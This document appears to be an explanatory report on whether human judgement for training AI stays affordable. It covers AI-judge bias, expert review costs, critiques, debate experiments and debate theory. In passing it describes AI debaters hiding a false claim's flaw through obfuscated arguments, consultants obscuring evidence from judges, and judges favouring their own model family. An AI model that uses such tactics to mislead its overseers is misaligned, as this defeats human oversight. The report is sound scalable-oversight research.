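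Developers can save more human labels by treating different kinds of prompt separately. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 95% of pairs in one half of the prompts and 60% in the other. With a single weight, the developer needs 70% of the original number of human labels. Using a separate weight for each half reduces that to 58%, and assigning about 70% of the human labels to the harder half reduces it to 50%. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* proves that leaving out AI labels in areas where they are misleading can also help. Most of these corrections assume that nobody used earlier labels to choose the pairs. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) removes this assumption for rankings of several models.

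### Errors that more AI labels don't remove

With a million AI labels, the random error in a win rate is only about a tenth of a percentage point. But if bias in the AI judge towards one policy's style raises that policy's win rate by five points, the estimate is still five points off.

Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 varied chains of reasoning per pair, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to as low as 72.8%. A panel of different judges helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time, but a majority of three near copies is right only about 80% of the time. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* warns that judges with different names or prompts can be near copies. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026),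 earlier research found that different model families had biases in the same directions.

Judges can also favour responses from their own model family. Xu and colleagues therefore used Claude to evaluate policies trained on GPT-4o's labels. This removes the most obvious source of bias, but not the biases that the two families share.

Better prompts can reduce some of these errors. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tested judges on pairs designed to expose particular biases. Telling Gemma 4 about its tendency to defer to apparent authority raised its accuracy on those pairs from 51% to 75%. Having it criticise its own first verdict raised its accuracy on pairs that test for a bias towards long answers from 76% to 92%. The developer has to know about a bias to name it in the prompt, so these gains don't extend to unknown biases.

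Not every suspected bias is a mistake. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examined a correction for length, which helped on a dataset where length was irrelevant to quality. But on a set of summaries where people had scored longer ones higher, the correction made the judge worse at finding the best. A developer needs human labels to tell which situation applies.

### How many labels it takes to check a judge

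Measuring an agreement rate of about 85% to within two percentage points takes around 1,200 human labels. At two minutes per label and $25 an hour, they cost about $1,000, which is little compared with the cost of labelling a whole training set. But the AI judge can do badly on one subject even when its average agreement is high. Checking 20 subjects to the same precision would take about 24,000 labels, more than WebGPT's dataset contains. Unell, Dullerud and colleagues point out in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* that these labels are especially expensive in fields such as medicine, where only experts can provide them.

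A developer may want a model to supply the reference answers too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, human experts scored 15 of the 54 code samples, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. Its agreement figures therefore mostly compare one model with another, as the paper acknowledges.

The check can also go out of date. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates may differ between the models under comparison. *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* uses a formula that corrects a judge's verdicts for its measured accuracy:

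true win rate = (observed win rate + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Here a is how often the judge is right when the new model's response is better, and b is how often it is right when the baseline's is better. Suppose both were 85% for earlier models, but the judge is biased toward the new model's style, so a is now 90% and b is 80%. If the two models are equally good, the judge gives the new one a win rate of 55%. A developer who corrects this using 85% for both would get 57%, which is further from the true value of 50%.

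*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for some uncertainty in the judge's error rates by setting limits on them instead of assuming exact values. Collecting human labels on the new model's own responses is safer. Zhou and colleagues' correction requires these labels, so it stays accurate when the judge's biases change, although it saves fewer human labels when the judge gets worse. A developer who relies on AI labels therefore still has to buy some human labels for each new model.

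## Whether human judgement stays affordable as models grow

A developer who buys human labels in several rounds pays:

cost = labels per round × hours per label × hourly pay × number of rounds

Active selection, pretraining and AI labels all reduce the number of human labels needed, but the other cost factors can grow at the same time. Suppose a developer needs 20,000 labels from experts who earn $100 an hour. At five minutes per label, one round costs about $167,000. If the model's work grows so long that each comparison takes two hours, the same round costs $4 million. A tenfold cut in labels, like the one Asghari and colleagues measured with a simulated judge, would lower that to $400,000, still more than twice the original cost.

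Each additional round of labelling adds to the cost. Meta went through six rounds for Llama 3, and six rounds of 20,000 two-hour labels would cost $24 million. Forty experts working full time could finish one round of 20,000 five-minute labels in about a week, but two-hour labels would take them 25 weeks. By then the developer may have replaced the model whose responses they were judging.

### Labels needed by stronger models

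Better pretraining reduces the number of labels a reward model needs, but size alone helps less reliably. A larger reward model saved many labels on Reddit summaries but far fewer on Anthropic's dialogue data. The clearest reduction came from pretraining on forum votes, but those votes taught the model about answers to questions, so this pretraining may help less with judging a 50-page report or a week of an agent's work.

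Stronger policies can also require more labels, because annotators face more near ties, as they did with Llama 2. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier work reporting that larger models write responses that are harder to criticise, although they also become better critics.

### How long judging takes

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent measurements of judging time. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience set tasks from their own work, such as preparing spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents. Other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled results from people and models. On 220 of these tasks, professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version. At median wages for each occupation, the review cost $86.

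Models can produce such work far faster than people can judge it. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the professionals, taking roughly four and a half minutes and less than a dollar per task. But someone who tried GPT-5 once, reviewed the result and redid the task whenever it fell short would finish only about 12% faster than by working alone, because reviewing and redoing would take up most of the time saved on writing.

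The 109 minutes cover only the first time each expert graded a given task. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average for all comparisons at "over an hour", so later comparisons were probably quicker because the expert already knew the task and its files. A developer could save time by having one expert judge several responses to each task. The same number of labels would then cover fewer tasks, though, and reward models usually learn more from new prompts than from extra responses to old ones.

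Reviewing the GDPval tasks took 27% as long as doing them, but nobody has shown how judging time grows for longer tasks. If that share stayed the same, judging a 40-hour project would take almost 11 hours and cost about $510 at the same wages, and 20,000 such labels would cost about $10 million.

Work done by and for AI agents is also slow to judge. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three engineers compared 40 pairs of plans and programs for testing AI agents. They had the agents' source code and records of the agents' actions, and they spent an average of 68 minutes on each pair. In medicine, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that 20 clinicians wrote 3,108 rubrics for judging AI-written clinical notes, at 17.7 minutes each. At $100 an hour, each rubric costs $29.50, while a model could write one for about two cents. Rubrics are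 more reusable than comparisons, though. If an AI judge applied each clinician-written rubric to 50 responses, the human cost would fall to 59 cents per response.

The table shows what 20,000 judgements of each kind would cost. The first two rows and the agent-testing row use assumed wages.

| Judgement | Time each | Hourly pay | Cost of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two short answers | 2 minutes (assumed) | $25 | $17,000 |
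| Comparing two answers with references, as for WebGPT | 10 minutes | $25 | $83,000 |
| Writing a clinical rubric | 17.7 minutes | $100 | $590,000 |
| Reviewing professional work | 109 minutes | About $47 | $1.7 million |
| Comparing agent-testing plans and code | 68 minutes | $100 | $2.3 million |

### Code review in practice

People don't always spend more time when the work is harder to check. Programmers usually submit a change to a shared project as a pull request, which another programmer can review before accepting. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that accepted pull requests from OpenAI's Codex closed after a median of 18 minutes, compared with 3.9 hours for people's. These times include waiting, so they don't show how long anyone spent reading. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of pull requests from AI agents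 in popular projects had no recorded review, although some maintainers may have read the code without commenting.

The evidence on how thoroughly people review AI-written code is mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports less discussion per changed line for agents' pull requests than for people's. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds when the code came from an AI. Agents may get simpler tasks, which would explain some of the short reviews. If reviewers are instead skimming difficult code, their verdicts take little effort but would make poor training labels.

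Automatic tests can't fully replace human reviewers. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real software problems, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some had poor style, and some broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of passing the tests on tasks that take a person 50 minutes, but an even chance of satisfying the maintainers only on tasks that take 8 minutes. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, so the results don't show what they could have achieved with a reviewer's help.

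The adjustment for inconsistency was large. METR also gave the maintainers human-written changes that the same projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Experts who compared the GDPval results agreed with one another 71% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's annotators did on much shorter responses. Spending more than an hour of expert time on each comparison therefore produced labels about as noisy as those that take minutes.

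### Critiques that help people find errors

Assistance can make a judgement more accurate, quicker or both. If errors are random, raising accuracy from 60% to 70% cuts the number of labels needed by three quarters, so assistance saves labelling time overall if each assisted label takes less than four times as long as an unassisted one.

The simplest form of assistance is a critique, in which a model lists possible problems with a response before a person judges it. In an OpenAI experiment from 2022, which *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reviews, critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. Critiques can also list problems that don't exist, and checking these takes time.

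People can also judge a critique instead of the original answer. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this on mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. A small model answered 46% of them correctly. People who critiqued its answers were right 53% of the time, and people who critiqued the model's own critiques were right 56% of the time. The percentages are consistent with a test of 128 questions, which is few enough that these gaps could be due to chance. On an English exam, people took 22.4 minutes to answer the questions themselves and 15.5 minutes to critique a larger model's critiques. If the labels were equally accurate, that would reduce the human time needed by 31%.

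Open consultancy, in which a person questions a model that is free to argue for its own answer, is a harder baseline for oversight methods to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged answers with different kinds of assistance, and no kind did better overall than open consultancy. When the model is already highly accurate, a person who usually defers to it will score well, so extra help has little room to improve on that. The paper reports finding no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy of a modern frontier model.

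Skywork AI got a more encouraging result for training labels, which were much more useful when annotators had search and AI tools. The tools let annotators look up facts and run code, which may matter more than hearing a model's opinion.

### Debate with human judges

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. The hope is that each model will point out the other's mistakes, so the judge needs less expertise than either model.

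In early experiments, debate helped judges when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but often helped little when everyone had the same information. Most of these studies compared debate with a form of consultancy in which a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when humans judged such consultancies, many of their errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

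Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 human judges in total. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and wrote pairs of true and false statements about them. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Each judge chose a statement, read one debate, and then chose again.

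| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, several judges with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvements from debate with one judge and from weighted voting were statistically significant, but the improvement on related subtopics was not, so it is weak evidence that the corrections carried over. The consultancy group started ten points higher than the debate group. With roughly a hundred people per experiment, the nine-point gap between their final scores could also be due to chance. The consultants had to defend assigned answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate is better than open consultancy.

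By the formula for random error, it takes about 43 labels from a judge who is right 57.6% of the time to match one perfect label, compared with 11 from a weighted vote that is right 65.3% of the time. Weighted voting therefore needs about a quarter as many verdicts, but each verdict requires a judgement from every panel member, so it saves human work with panels of three but not with panels of five.

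Debate was less reliable when weaker models were the judges. In the same study, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation, based on experiments in which one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another critiqued it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by up to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to summarise the critique without checking it.

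A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. If human judges behave the same way, a developer could save much of the reading time that a full debate requires. Whether they do remains to be tested, since the experiments used only AI judges and tasks with known answers.

### Learning from easy tasks and weak supervisors

Developers could avoid the longest judgements if a reward model trained on easy tasks also worked on hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested a version of this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024). They trained language models on easy questions, such as school science, and tested them on harder ones, up to university level. The models often did about as well as models trained on hard questions. Hard questions cost more to label and their labels contain more mistakes,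 so it can be better to spend a labelling budget on easy ones.

These were questions with known answers, and there is less evidence for human preferences. Encouragingly, Kaufmann and colleagues' reward model kept improving on the much harder RewardBench 2 as they added ordinary comparisons. But Anthropic's reward models were less accurate on pairs of good responses, the kind a strong policy produces. No experiment has yet shown that labels on short answers can train a reward model to judge a week of professional work.

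A related idea is to train a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels and have it correct some of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model's labels in place of fallible human ones. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model could reach about the level of GPT-3.5. The strong model already had much of the knowledge needed, and the labels served mainly to specify the task. Results were much worse for reward modelling, where the strong model usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap between its weak supervisor and a strong model trained on the correct labels.

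Supervision also becomes harder as the gap in ability between supervisor and model widens. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that tested oversight in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but every method's success rate fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Judging one step of a long argument

In theory, debate might keep judging time from growing with the length of the work. Suppose a model writes a large pull request and a second model claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step. The second disputes a single step, which depends on how a library behaves, and the argument narrows to which version of the library is in use. A person can check that in a minute without reading the rest of the code.

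*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves a version of this idea. The first debater writes out a complete argument, including what a person would say at every step that calls for judgement. The second debater may point to one step as wrong, and the person judges only that step. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the number of human judgements per debate doesn't depend on the length of the argument. An honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computing, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing.

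When people judge inconsistently, the first debater has to state what share of them would agree with each step. For example, a model reviewing research on caffeine and learning might exclude a study and predict that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the second debater disputes the prediction, the developer puts the question to a group of people and checks whether the share is close to three quarters.

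The number of judgements then grows with K², where K measures how fragile the argument is. If changing people's answers by one percentage point can change the chance of the final conclusion by at most two points, K is 2. The method saves work only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps, so for an argument with 10,000 steps, K must be well below 100.

The theorem shows how the number of human answers grows with the length of the argument, but even a constant number can be very large. In the published protocol with K = 1, the judge must be able to detect an error of 1 in 600 in the predicted share, which under its formula requires about 20 million human answers to the disputed question. The proof's constants are loose, and a developer who could tolerate an error of five percentage points would need only about 600 answers by the simple voting formula.

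The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- **Checkable steps:** People could in principle verify the whole argument, given enough time.
- **Accurate predictions:** The debaters know how people would judge any step.
- **Sound human judgement:** People may be inconsistent, but their typical answer is right. The proof doesn't cover questions on which most people are wrong.
- **Separate questioning:** The judge can question independent copies of each debater, to catch inconsistent answers.

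These counts are for a single debate, and training takes many debates. Debate therefore reduces the hours per label more than the number of labels. If it replaced a two-hour review with a five-minute check by one person, 20,000 labels would again cost $167,000 instead of $4 million.

### Later versions of the theory

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the problem can be solved by a circuit of s simple logical operations, called gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, then checks its output and two inputs, which takes three more:

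bits read ≤ log₂ s + 3

The judge must read about 23 bits of the debate transcript for a circuit with a million gates and about 33 for one with a billion, so making the problem a thousand times larger adds only ten bits. No method can do much better when the answer depends on every part of the input. But reading a bit is far simpler than deciding whether a medical study is flawed. The proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open how many bits the judge would need to read if some steps required human judgement.

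Real debaters have limited computing power, which creates a problem called obfuscated arguments. A debater can split a false claim into many parts so that everyone knows one part is wrong but nobody can find it. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, when a quick test shows that it isn't. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent would have to find a factor to refute this, which can be practically impossible.

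*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the opponent estimates the probability that each part of the first debater's argument is true, instead of having to find the mistake. The first debater must then pick an estimate that is too high or too low. If neither can locate the flaw, the first debater gains almost nothing. The debate continues on the chosen part, and a person judges only the final, smallest question.

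Some correct arguments lose too. An honest debater is sure to win only with a stable argument, one where small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. An argument based on the majority of many medical studies is stable, while a long series of steps that must all hold is much less so. The argument must also have few parts, because the proof's bound on the opponent's computing grows about eightfold with each extra part. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

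*How to Avoid Debate* removes the second debater, since two equally able models, one of them honest, may not be available. A person can verify a single model's work efficiently if the conclusion would stay the same when a small share of the human answers were wrong, or if the answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. Human judgements are unlikely to follow such a pattern, so the first condition seems more useful in practice.

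Dividing a task can still leave questions that are hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how much one experiment reveals about another AI system. Experts may disagree about that even after a debate has isolated the question, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole conclusion. According to the paper, dividing the task is still useful when each part is easier to judge than the whole.

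### Price or ability

One view is that human labels are becoming a minor cost. Twenty thousand comparisons of short answers cost less than $20,000, AI judges can handle many of the easy pairs, and developers can reuse public datasets. A large AI company could also afford the $1.7 million for 20,000 reviews of professional work. A university group could not, but it could probably afford labels for short answers.

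The other view is that the limit is people's ability to judge. Xing argues that choosing better questions can't make up for differences people fail to notice, and that an oversight method helps only if it makes people notice more. Judges in the study by Carro and colleagues were right 41.3% of the time before the debates. A reward model trained on such labels would learn the wrong answers, and more labels would make it more confident in them.

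Label accuracy can affect the budget more than wages or judging time. The table covers a hypothetical task in which 1,000 perfect labels would be enough, each label takes two hours at $100 an hour, and errors are random.

| Judge picks the better response | Labels needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 84% of the time | 2,200 | $430,000 |
| 70% | 6,300 | $1.3 million |
| 57.6% | 43,000 | $8.7 million |
| 52% | 625,000 | $125 million |
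| 50% | No number is enough | No budget is enough |

On this evidence, price is a smaller problem than accuracy wherever people can still judge reasonably well, even on work that takes hours to review. As their accuracy approaches 50%, the cost rises without limit, and a tenfold saving in labels makes up for only a small loss of accuracy. At two hours per label, for example, a fall in accuracy from 60% to 53% would cancel that saving.

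Before placing a large order, a developer can estimate experts' accuracy by having them judge work of known quality under the same time limits and with the same tools. At these rates, about 100 judgements would measure accuracy to within ten percentage points for $20,000, and about 400 would measure it to within five points for $80,000. Either test would cost far less than buying thousands of labels from experts who were only guessing.
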